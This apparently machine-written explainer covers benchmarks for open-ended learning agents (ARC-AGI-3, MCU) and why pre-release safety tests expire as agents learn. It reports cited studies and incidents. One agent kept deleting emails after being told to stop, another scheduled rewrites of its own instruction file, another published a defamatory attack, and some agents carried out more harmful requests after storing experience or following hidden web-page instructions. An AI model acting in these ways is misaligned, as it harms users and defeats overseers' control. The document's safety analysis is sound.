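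The protocol leaves out much of open-ended learning. Its designers know that every goal will be an arrangement of objects, so a robot that spent its exploration time discovering how to clean a plate gets no credit. The camera, arm and gripper also stay the same. And because exploration ends when the test begins, a single score doesn't show whether the robot was still improving or had stopped improving halfway through exploration.

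Repeating the test would help with the last problem. Every month, the tester could copy the robot's software, stop the copy from storing anything new, and give it freshly drawn goals while the original keeps exploring. The scores would form a learning curve, and the original wouldn't learn from the tests. Each score would apply only to the copy that took the test, and safety tests of agents that keep learning have the same limitation.

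### Games without instructions

REAL's robot is given its goals in the second phase, but in the newer benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent must also work out the goals itself. The benchmark is a collection of small games, each with several levels. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It knows which actions are available and that it should try to win, but it isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning. The game waits for the agent's next action, so reacting quickly doesn't help.

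The designers tried to rule out outside knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and bouncing, so they allowed no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. They also checked the games for similarity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. To exclude lucky wins, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were less strict about the first level, which serves as a tutorial.

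Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing models through their developers' online services, and 55 are for the competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less with them.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, it scores (h/a)². An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The following example uses invented results for a game with six levels.

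| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 6 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 + 5 + 0 = 10.5 and the weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 50% for the game. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

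An agent can score above 100% on a level by beating the baseline. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* caps a level's score at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. The difference has little effect because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of completed levels (here 15/21, or 71%), so extra credit can only make up for slow play on other levels.

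To save money, the testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. They consider the effect on scores negligible, since an agent that slow would earn at most 4% for the level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that discovers the rules late on level 2 may also lose the chance to attempt later levels, which count more toward the score.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that, for each game, at least two of about ten members of the public completed every level at their first attempt. The foundation excluded games that did not meet this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten players solved one game, but only 2 of 14 solved another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3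 benchmark* (2026) estimates from these records that the average tester would score 48%.

The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's result. ARC Prize changed it to the median because one lucky early choice could make the old baseline almost impossible to match. The median includes only people who completed the level, so an agent that scores 100% is doing considerably better than the typical person who played.

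### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A much simpler system had won a preview competition the year before, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those first, which is close to using a novelty reward.

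Some of the models' difficulty came from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and keeps its history. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, with only short notes to help. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

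ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. With the standard harness, every model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses the memory features that each company built for its own model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% with the adapter.

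The table below combines these figures with ARC Prize's list of results and the standard scores from the competition's December 4 announcement, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The leading models can now efficiently work out unfamiliar controls, rules and goals in games of this kind. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. The leading models' best scores are now too close to tell them apart, but their scores with the standard harness still differ and rank them in a different order.

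Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above 7.8%. A buyer should test a model in a harness that gives it the memory it will have in use, while a researcher comparing models needs the same harness for all of them.

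Small systems have also improved. The competition that ran alongside these tests gave entrants limited hardware and no internet access. The agent described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on one graphics card for nine hours. It tried short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The agent's network was not trained on the test games, so what it learned about each game was in its context and those files. Faisal reports that the winning entry scored 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

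### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an agent learns, but gives little evidence of whether it would keep learning. Most people need only a few minutes to play one of the games. Each game is scored separately, so an agent gains nothing by building up a library over months. The observation format and the small set of possible actions also stay fixed throughout a game. ARC Prize itself describes the rules and goals as closed-ended and does not consider the benchmark representative of the real world's open-endedness. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, according to Faisal.

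MCU (Minecraft Universe), a 2025 framework for testing open-ended game agents, contains 3,452 short tasks in 11 categories and can combine them into longer ones. Pairs alone would give almost six million combinations, though many would make little sense. Some tasks, such as building a good-looking house, have no simple test of success, so a model that can process images scores the agent's play. Its scores agreed with human ratings 91.5% of the time.

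This breadth makes MCU useful for testing an agent that will receive many different requests. But the agent is given each task, so it doesn't have to find its own goals, and its language model was probably trained on a lot of text about Minecraft. The automatic scoring also limits how finely MCU can rank agents. If about one judgement in twelve is wrong and the errors favour a particular style of play, a lead of a few points may come from scoring errors rather than better play.

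### Comparing agents with different actions

Two open-ended learners may start with the same actions and end with different ones. Suppose robot E uses only primitive actions and clears a table in 120 steps. Robot F has learned skills and needs only 30 decisions, but these take 150 primitive steps. Counting decisions makes F look four times as fast, although E finishes first if every primitive step takes the same time. The tester should therefore give both robots the same limit on primitive steps and count every primitive step a skill takes toward that limit.

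The budget also has to include practice. If a robot takes 10,000 steps to learn skills that save 20 steps per table, it has to clear 500 tables before the skills have saved as many steps as the practice took. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how long the owner will keep the robot.

The number of primitive steps is no longer a common measure when one robot has new hardware. A robot with a motorised key can open the front door in one step, while a robot without one can't open it at all. The tester can separately measure how well each robot does with its own equipment and how well each does on tasks that both sets of equipment allow. The first result is useful to a buyer, and the second is more informative about learning.

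ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions that affect the game. In an experiment where GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, it built its own tools for a maze game, including a route finder, a model of moving guards and a program that checked its predictions. None of this work added to its action count. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

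Computation therefore needs a separate budget, measured over the whole task. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 on the highest reasoning setting, and 38.6% at a cost of $48,090 on the medium setting. Limiting the reasoning per move could have made the test more expensive and a less accurate measure of what the model can do.

The test should use tasks that neither the agent nor its developers have worked on. When the ARC team tried harnesses that researchers had built for a few public games, results on other games varied widely. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100% with its agent system AVO, reportedly on the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* keeps public-game scores off the official leaderboard because a program that replays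 recorded human moves can also reach 100%.

Keeping the exact tasks secret may not be enough to make them unfamiliar. While solving a puzzle from the earlier ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The ARC team concluded that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles can do well on a secret one without being good at unfamiliar tasks, so the hidden tasks should differ in kind from the published ones.

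A tester can measure how much a finished agent relies on its stored skills by removing the skill library and repeating the test with the same budget. This may exaggerate the skills' value, because an agent that has always had a skill for opening drawers may never have learned to open them without it. Comparing the original agent with a control agent trained for just as long without a library gives a fairer estimate of what storing skills adds.

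Repeating the test in one world mostly measures luck within that world. Suppose scores vary by 10 points (one standard deviation) between worlds and by another 10 between runs in the same world. With W worlds and R runs in each, the standard error of the average is

√(10²/W + 10²/(W × R)).

An estimate of how an agent would do in a new world has an error of 10.5 points if it comes from ten runs in one world, but 4.5 points if it comes from one run in each of ten worlds. OpenKAGE's results all come from one Minecraft world, so they are also imprecise about performance in new worlds. If two agents play in the same worlds, the tester can also compare them world by world, which stops an easy world from favouring one of them.

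### Choosing a test

1. Decide whether the question is about continued learning or about which agent learns better, and over what period. An owner who will replace the robot in two years doesn't need evidence about the next twenty.
2. For continued learning, plot newly mastered goals and retained goals over that whole period, and confirm each pass with fresh attempts. If the curve goes flat, check the logs for unlisted behaviour, then try more varied tasks before blaming the learner.
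3. To compare learners, match the test to what will be unknown in use. The two-phase protocol suits a robot that can explore before its owner gives it goals. Unpublished games with hidden rules, in the style of ARC-AGI-3, suit an agent that must discover its goals and controls. A broad collection such as MCU suits an agent that people will tell what to do.
4. Fix the budgets of primitive steps and computing, the harness and the worlds before the first run. Include an agent without the skill library and one that has had no chance to explore.
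5. If the agent will gain or lose tools in use, change its tools during the test too. None of the three ready-made tests does this. The tester could add a suction cup after 1,000 tables, disable the wrist after 2,000, and count how many tables each robot needs to make good use of the cup and to recover from the loss of the wrist.

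## Why a safety test made before release can stop being valid

Suppose the manufacturer of the table-clearing robot tests its safety before shipping it. Over 1,000 tables, the robot breaks two glasses and never goes near the stove. Six months later, it has learned to open drawers and carry stacked plates, and its owner has given it the motorised key. The test result still holds for the robot as it was shipped, but it doesn't cover these new abilities.

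### When a certificate runs out

In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) turn this worry into a general argument. They adopt the definition of Hughes and colleagues, in which an open-ended system keeps producing outputs that an observer finds both novel and learnable, and add a measure of harm. Let R(t, t′) be the harm that a tester who has watched the system until time t expects from its output at a later time t′. The output counts as acceptably safe if R(t, t′) is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* with

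R(t, t′) ≤ ε and R(t, t*) > ε.

In other words, outputs that a tester judges safe at one time don't vouch for later, newer ones.

Suppose the tester accepts up to $1 of expected damage a day. In March she expects the robot to cause $0.40 of damage a day in April and $3 a day in September. Under the formula, this is a failure, but she knows in March that the robot will be too risky by September, so she can put an expiry date on the certificate. It would be worse if she expected $0.40 for September too, and raised her estimate to $3 only after seeing the robot's new skills. The formula doesn't cover this case because both of its estimates use what the tester knows at time t. Sheth and colleagues surely mean to include it, since they stress how hard it is to foresee later outputs. To cover it, the second condition would have to be R(t*, t*) > ε.

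### Novel but harmless

Later outputs can be hard to predict, as the definition implies, and still be harmless. The agent that counts ever higher meets the definition for some observers, but no number it reaches will hurt anyone. Its expected harm is always zero, so certification never fails.

Sheth and colleagues concede that a parallel formula about alignment, meaning how well an output agrees with human values, can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone. The same is true of a formula about harm, so the argument needs a further premise about how often new outputs are harmful.

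Suppose each new skill a robot learns has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one of n skills is dangerous is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is 39.5% after 50 skills and 86.6% after 200, and it approaches 100% as the robot keeps learning. If the chance for each skill instead starts at 1% and halves with every new skill, the chance that at least one is dangerous never exceeds 2%, even if the robot learns new skills forever. Which assumption is right depends on what the agent can access. A robot that only rearranges plates has far fewer ways to do damage than a software agent with the password to a payment system.

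Learnability also helps the tester, because in August she can predict the September robot better than she could in March. The argument is therefore much stronger against relying on a single test than against testing in general.

### What the designer wants and what the agent pursues

A test can also stop being valid because it measures behaviour, and two agents with different goals may behave alike until one of them gains a new action. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels at which an open-ended search can depart from its designer's intentions. Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if someone had started it to produce beneficial intelligence. The robot's column is invented.

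| Level | Evolution | Table-clearing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective: what the designer wants | Beneficial general intelligence | Dishes in the rack, nothing broken or lost |
| Explicit incentives: what the search rewards | Surviving and reproducing | Getting better at new goals |
| Agent incentives: what the resulting agent pursues | Food, sex and other things that once helped reproduction | Perhaps an empty tabletop, wherever the dishes go |

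In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentives nearly always directly match what the designer wants. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentives are often only a guess about what will eventually lead to something useful, so they can more easily differ from what the designer wants.

The third level can diverge from the second when surroundings change. Hunger kept people's ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Similarly, a robot whose goal is an empty tabletop may put every dish in the rack, and pass the safety test, as long as the rack is the only place it can reach. Once it learns to open the bin, it may start throwing plates away. No amount of factory testing would have revealed the difference between the two levels if none of the actions available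 to the robot then could expose it.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every gap between a search's incentives and its agents' behaviour as a fault. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people can use it to pursue justice or knowledge instead of having as many children as possible. An open-ended search might likewise produce agents that are better than its incentives, but a tester can't certify in advance that it will.

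How well people can steer an open-ended search is also uncertain. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did serious ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring this in software by running a search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies end up far apart, a safety test of one is weak evidence about the others.

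### 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples

Two skills that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. A robot that can light a candle and spread a tablecloth can also spread the cloth over the lit candle. With 50 skills there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. One more skill adds 50 pairs and 1,225 triples. At one minute per triple, testing the first 50 skills would take almost 14 days, and adding the 51st would take another 20 hours. A library of 132 skills, about the average size in the Minecraft groups of OpenKAGE after 30 game days, has 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples.

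These figures count all possible interactions, and far fewer are dangerous. If five of the robot's skills involve heat and eight involve cloth, a tester worried about fire can start with the 40 pairs that combine one of each. But she is then relying on her own judgment of which skills affect each other, and that judgment can be wrong if the agent finds new uses for old skills.

Language-model agents already have this problem with tools they write themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agent wrote a tool for a harmless first task, such as unpacking an archive file. The second task was riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a path that pointed outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. The tool was vulnerable in 34.5% of the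 second tasks, and in another 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check when using it. Inspecting each tool alone would have missed almost half of the unsafe cases. Another language model judged which behaviour was unsafe, so the exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Less safe after harmless work

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents become less safe as they learn. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped, while its language model stayed the same. Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4%, and it produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

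Changes to an agent's workflow had a similar effect. A program searched for the best sequence of steps for solving coding problems, and selected one that writes three answers and combines them into one. Nothing in this workflow would have looked wrong to a reader, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

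Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Models that trained themselves on their own tasks became gradually less safe over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent's safety stayed stable for many rounds, then collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The timing is rough because the agent was tested with only ten questions every ten rounds. Still, a test at round 50 would have given a reassuring result that was out of date ten rounds later.

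Testers can miss a gradual decline in safety if they compare each version only with the one before. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. After 50 generations, it retains 0.99^50, or about 60%, of its original compliance. These figures are illustrative, and real losses may vary in size or stop.

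The results of Shao and colleagues don't show whether the content of the experience makes an agent less safe or whether any long addition to the model's input would. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). Their agents collected experience only from harmless web or household tasks, and then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the experimenters replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful household requests that the agents carried out.

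| Model | No experience | Extra text of equal length | With experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

Some of the increases with experience are small enough to be due to chance, but the direction is the same every time. When the agents used a fixed store of experience instead of one that kept growing, all seven models in the study became less safe on all three benchmarks. None of the models returned to its original level during the longer runs. Zhao and colleagues explain that records of successful work show an agent how to proceed but almost never when to stop.

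Part of the increase comes from the agents becoming more competent. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the experience mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent had seemed safe in these cases because it couldn't complete the task. A test made before release gives the same result for such an agent as for one that refuses, and the difference appears only when the agent improves.

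These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may resist more harmful requests. Shao and colleagues found that simple remedies recovered some of the lost safety. When they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but still far below the original 99.4%.

A test of competence can also stop being valid, because agents lose abilities they had mastered when they update their workflows, skills, memories or model parameters, according to *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026). If the robot loses the ability to stop when a child runs past, this is also a safety problem.

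### Skills that break the rules

An agent that stores every behaviour that worked will also store the ones that worked by breaking a rule. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHarness*, measured how often this happens with agents that operate websites, using a benchmark with written safety policies for each site. They compared three ways of learning skills:

- ASI, which turns successful attempts at training tasks into skills, produced 16 skills, and 12 of them (75.0%) broke a policy.
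- SkillWeaver, which invents its own practice tasks, produced 39 skills, and 17 (43.6%) broke a policy.
- SkillHarness, their own method, produced 46 skills, and one (2.2%) broke a policy.

SkillHarness learns from failures and detected risks as well as successes. Each skill has conditions for its use, such as the user having agreed to submit the data. If the conditions don't hold, the agent makes a new plan for the step instead of running the stored code. When the experimenters removed these conditions, attackers who hid instructions in web pages succeeded 10.8% of the time instead of 1.2%.

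The difference between the methods is large, but with one violation in 46 skills, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. The 57.1% reduction the paper highlights matches the gap in percentage points between SkillHarness and the average of the other two methods.

Stored skills can also make an agent more vulnerable to attack. On a second benchmark, hidden instructions succeeded in 20.0% of attempts by an agent with no skill library and in 67.5% of attempts by the same kind of agent with ASI's skills. With SkillHarness, the figure was 2.5%.

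These guards depend on someone or something having already recognised the risk. SkillHarness keeps a detected risk only if a safety policy exists, and a designer who doesn't know the tasks will have trouble writing a complete policy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks unlike any the agent met during learning can still get through.

### The same agent in changed surroundings

A safety test can stop being valid even if the agent learns nothing. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent, its task and the safety rules fixed, and changes only the agent's surroundings, such as files, tools and stored notes. An attacking program chooses each change based on how the agent responded to the last one. In long and complicated tasks, these changes caused safety failures more often than changing the instructions alone. Both the model and the software around it affected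 the outcome.

The OpenART results show that passing a safety test in one set of surroundings is weak evidence about how an agent will behave in another. This makes it even harder to judge the safety of an agent whose abilities and surroundings change together. The results don't show how often ordinary surroundings would cause the same failures, because an adversary chooses the changes. They also provide no evidence about new abilities, since the agents don't gain any.

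### What happened with OpenClaw

Sheth and colleagues support their argument with several incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and became popular in early 2026. It connects to email and messaging services. According to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*, it keeps its configuration, memory and skills in text files that it can edit. The agent had gained a new ability in only some of these incidents.

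In the best-known case, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It began deleting them and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

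According to Yue, whom Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the agent's history, which means shortening older text to make room. Her instruction was lost in the process. She had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where this never happened. The incident is a good example of a test that didn't match real use. It doesn't show that learning can make a test invalid, because the agent had learned nothing new.

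In another incident, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to SOUL.md, a file that guides its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues take this account from a vendor's blog. Better sources confirm that OpenClaw agents can change themselves in this way, but not that the incident happened. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports that the system updates its own instruction and memory files. *Self-Improving Agent v3*, a skill listed in OpenClaw's ClawHub catalogue, offers a nightly job that rewrites such files with new lessons. It also offers a check that recreates the job if it is missing. ClawHub flags this skill as suspicious. A job like this mainly changes what the agent pursues, which is the third level in Ecoffet and colleagues' scheme, and may leave what it can do unchanged.

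A user who carefully tests an agent before adding a malicious skill learns nothing from the test about the danger of that skill. In less than a week, attackers published more than 230 malicious skills on GitHub and ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill catalogue. The skills were disguised as trading bots, financial assistants and similar tools, and they tricked people into installing software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Users downloaded them thousands of times. These skills are a separate problem from the 512 vulnerabilities that Sheth and colleagues write were found in ClawHub by an audit. According to Kaspersky, which they cite, the audit found those vulnerabilities in OpenClaw itself, and eight were critical.

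A safety test can also stop being valid when the model behind an agent changes, as another OpenClaw case shows. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun wrote and published an attack on him after he rejected its code for a widely used programming library. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator had switched it between several AI models. Even if the operator had tested the agent with one model, there would have been little reason to trust the result with the next.

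### Do safety, speed and novelty exclude one another?

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma in which improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off structural but don't derive it from their definition.

Making an agent safer can require making it slower or less inventive. Suppose an agent writes 30 skills a day and an inspector can check only ten. She can let 20 through unchecked, slow the agent down, or restrict it to small variations on skills she already knows, which take less time to check. But if better software lets her check 30 a day, the agent can become safer without becoming slower or less inventive. The trade-off is unavoidable only when a system already makes the best possible use of its resources, which few systems do.

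SkillHarness suggests that current systems have room to improve. With the same number of practice rounds on each site, it learned more skills than SkillWeaver, and far fewer of them broke a policy. Agents using its skills completed 33.2% of tasks on the benchmark with safety policies, compared with 12.3% for SkillWeaver. This counts against the claim that safer systems must learn more slowly or be less useful. Whether they must also learn less novel skills is less clear, because the experiments didn't measure novelty. SkillHarness looks for skills in nine preset families, such as searching and sorting, and its designers acknowledge that this limits what it can discover. Some of the gain in safety may therefore have come from learning less novel skills.

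Sheth and colleagues cite OpenClaw as evidence for the trilemma because it grew to more than 300,000 users within 60 days while its security lagged behind. But Kaspersky found that the catalogue had no moderation. Although the case shows that people may choose speed over safety when nobody stops them, it doesn't show that a moderated catalogue would have had to grow slowly or offer only familiar skills.

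### Open-ended search as a testing tool

Some researchers see open-endedness mainly as a way to make AI safer. A search that keeps generating new attacks can find weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss, and developers can then train the model to resist them. OpenART works on the same principle, since its attacks improve with each response from the agent. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit but warn that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can use an open-ended search in the laboratory to test a model that stays fixed after release. The warning matters much more if the released system is itself open-ended.

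Another objection is that heavy constraints would remove what makes open-ended systems worth having. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The controlled society would probably make much less progress, but the free one might also discover and publish better ways of making biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the right balance between freedom and control.

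Zhao and colleagues measured this drawback on a small scale. They let agents keep memories of refusing 50 harmful tasks alongside memories of ordinary work. This greatly reduced the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too readily. A household robot with the same fault might refuse to clear a bread knife from the table after a meal.

Sheth and colleagues say they don't want to restrict open-ended research broadly, and that the right amount of freedom depends on how serious and reversible a failure would be. By that standard, the robot's owner could let it invent new ways to fold napkins without retesting, but require a new test whenever it learns to do something with the stove.

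## Deploying an agent that keeps gaining abilities

A robot's manufacturer and owner have several decisions to make. They have to decide whether it should keep learning after release at all before they decide which activities require a new test. For example, a rule might let the robot fold napkins in any way but require a new test for anything involving the stove.

### Should learning stop at release?

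If the manufacturer stops the robot from learning after release, only a change in its surroundings can make the safety test out of date. Every robot with the same software also has the same faults, so one repair fixes them all. But the robot can't learn where its owner keeps the cups, and an owner who bought it for open-ended learning doesn't get that.

A developer who freezes an agent has to freeze everything it stores, including its notes and skill library as well as its network. Shao and colleagues found that new notes alone can make an agent less safe.

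With continuous learning, the agent uses what it has learned at once, so it adapts quickly, but nobody has tested the exact version that is running. A compromise is to let a copy learn and to release its new skills in batches. If a batch comes out every week, the robot may have to wait a week for a skill it needs, but the tester has a fixed version to test. Batches are the better default for any agent whose mistakes can do more harm than breaking a glass. Continuous learning is reasonable for choices where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as the order in which the robot picks up plates.

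### Who may add actions, and where the agent tries them

The agent can build skills itself from its existing commands, as long as someone checks them. But a person should add anything that lets it have new kinds of effects, such as a motorised key or a payment password, and the list of permissions should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Skills from strangers need the same caution as new hardware, since some in OpenClaw's catalogue were malicious.

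The agent then needs somewhere to try a new skill. A simulator is cheap, but it may not capture how slippery a wet glass is. A test kitchen with plastic cups is more realistic but costs more. Software agents can use a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts their access to files, tools and networks. Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes and limits on real-world actions while oversight methods are still immature.

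### Ten hours of review a day

Before anyone keeps a skill, a reviewer should check that it works as described, uses only the permissions it needs and breaks no rules. The reviewer should also run it together with other skills that handle the same objects, to catch dangerous combinations.

Suppose reviewing a skill takes 15 minutes and the agent writes 40 skills a day. Each day's skills then take ten hours to review. A reviewer who has six hours a day gets through 24 skills, so the queue grows by 16 a day. After 30 days, 480 skills are waiting, and a new one waits 20 days for its turn.

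The table compares some remedies. It assumes that two of the 40 skills are dangerous and that the reviewer recognises every dangerous skill she looks at.

| Remedy | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Dangerous skills missed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Review a skill only when the agent wants to reuse it | 14 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Lenient screening program: flags 90% of dangerous skills and 20% of harmless ones | 9.4 | 2.4 | 73 |
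| Strict screening program: flags 99% and 60% | 24.8 | 6.2 | 7 |
| Small changes only: 30 minor revisions at 5 minutes, 10 new skills at 15 | 40 | 5 | 0 |

The simplest way to reduce the number of skills that need review is to cap how many the agent learns, but a fixed cap discards good skills along with bad ones. Reviewing a skill only when the agent tries to reuse it is less wasteful, since many stored skills may never be reused. The Minecraft agents in OpenKAGE called only about 35% of the skills they had stored. Each skill stays in the test environment until it is reviewed, so the owner sometimes has to wait to use it.

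Automatic screening saves the most time, but its errors add up over a year. Sheth and colleagues suggest several layers, in which monitors that need little computing check everything and pass doubtful cases to monitors that need more. OpenAI describes a working system like this for its own models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors.

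Sheth and colleagues also propose limits on how much may change from one step to the next. Minor revisions to a familiar skill are quicker to review than a new skill, but they add up, so the reviewer should compare each version with the last one that passed a full test.

The remedies work well together. If the strict program screens only the skills that the agent wants to reuse, the reviewer has about two hours of work a day and misses two or three dangerous skills a year. This assumes that the agent reuses dangerous skills no more often than harmless ones. If dangerous shortcuts are the quickest way to finish a chore, the agent will reuse them more often.

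### Shields and confidence bounds

The agent must practice some skills in the real kitchen, where reviewing them beforehand can't prevent every accident. Safe-exploration methods restrict what the agent may try while it is learning. Sheth and colleagues list shields and confidence bounds among the candidate methods for open-ended systems.

A shield is a program between the policy and the motors. The designer first uses a model of the dynamics to calculate a set W of states from which the robot can avoid harm for as long as it runs. The shield then allows an action only if every state that might follow it is in W.

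Suppose a glass stands on a table and its state is its distance from the edge, measured in cells. At cell 0, it has fallen. A push towards the edge moves it one or two cells. Every cell from 1 upwards is in W, because the robot can always leave the glass alone. From cell 3, a push leads to cell 2 or 1, so the shield allows it. From cell 2, a push might lead to cell 0, so the shield blocks it. If the model is right, the robot will never push the glass off the table, however bad its current policy is. But if the table is wet and the glass can slide three cells, the shield still allows the push from cell 3, and the glass may fall.

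Confidence bounds don't require a complete model. The robot starts with behaviour that is known to be safe and extends it in small steps. Suppose it carries a cup at 0.3 metres per second, and measurements put the gap between the liquid and the rim at 18 to 22 millimetres. The gap must stay above 5. If the designer assumes that the gap shrinks by at most 10 millimetres for every extra 0.1 metres per second, the worst case at speed v is

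18 − 100 (v − 0.3) millimetres.

This reaches 5 at 0.43 metres per second, so the robot may go up to that speed. If the smallest possible gap at that speed is 13 millimetres, the same calculation gives a new maximum of 0.51 metres per second. More refined versions use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every speed. The robot then tries a speed only if the estimate is above the limit by a chosen number of standard deviations.

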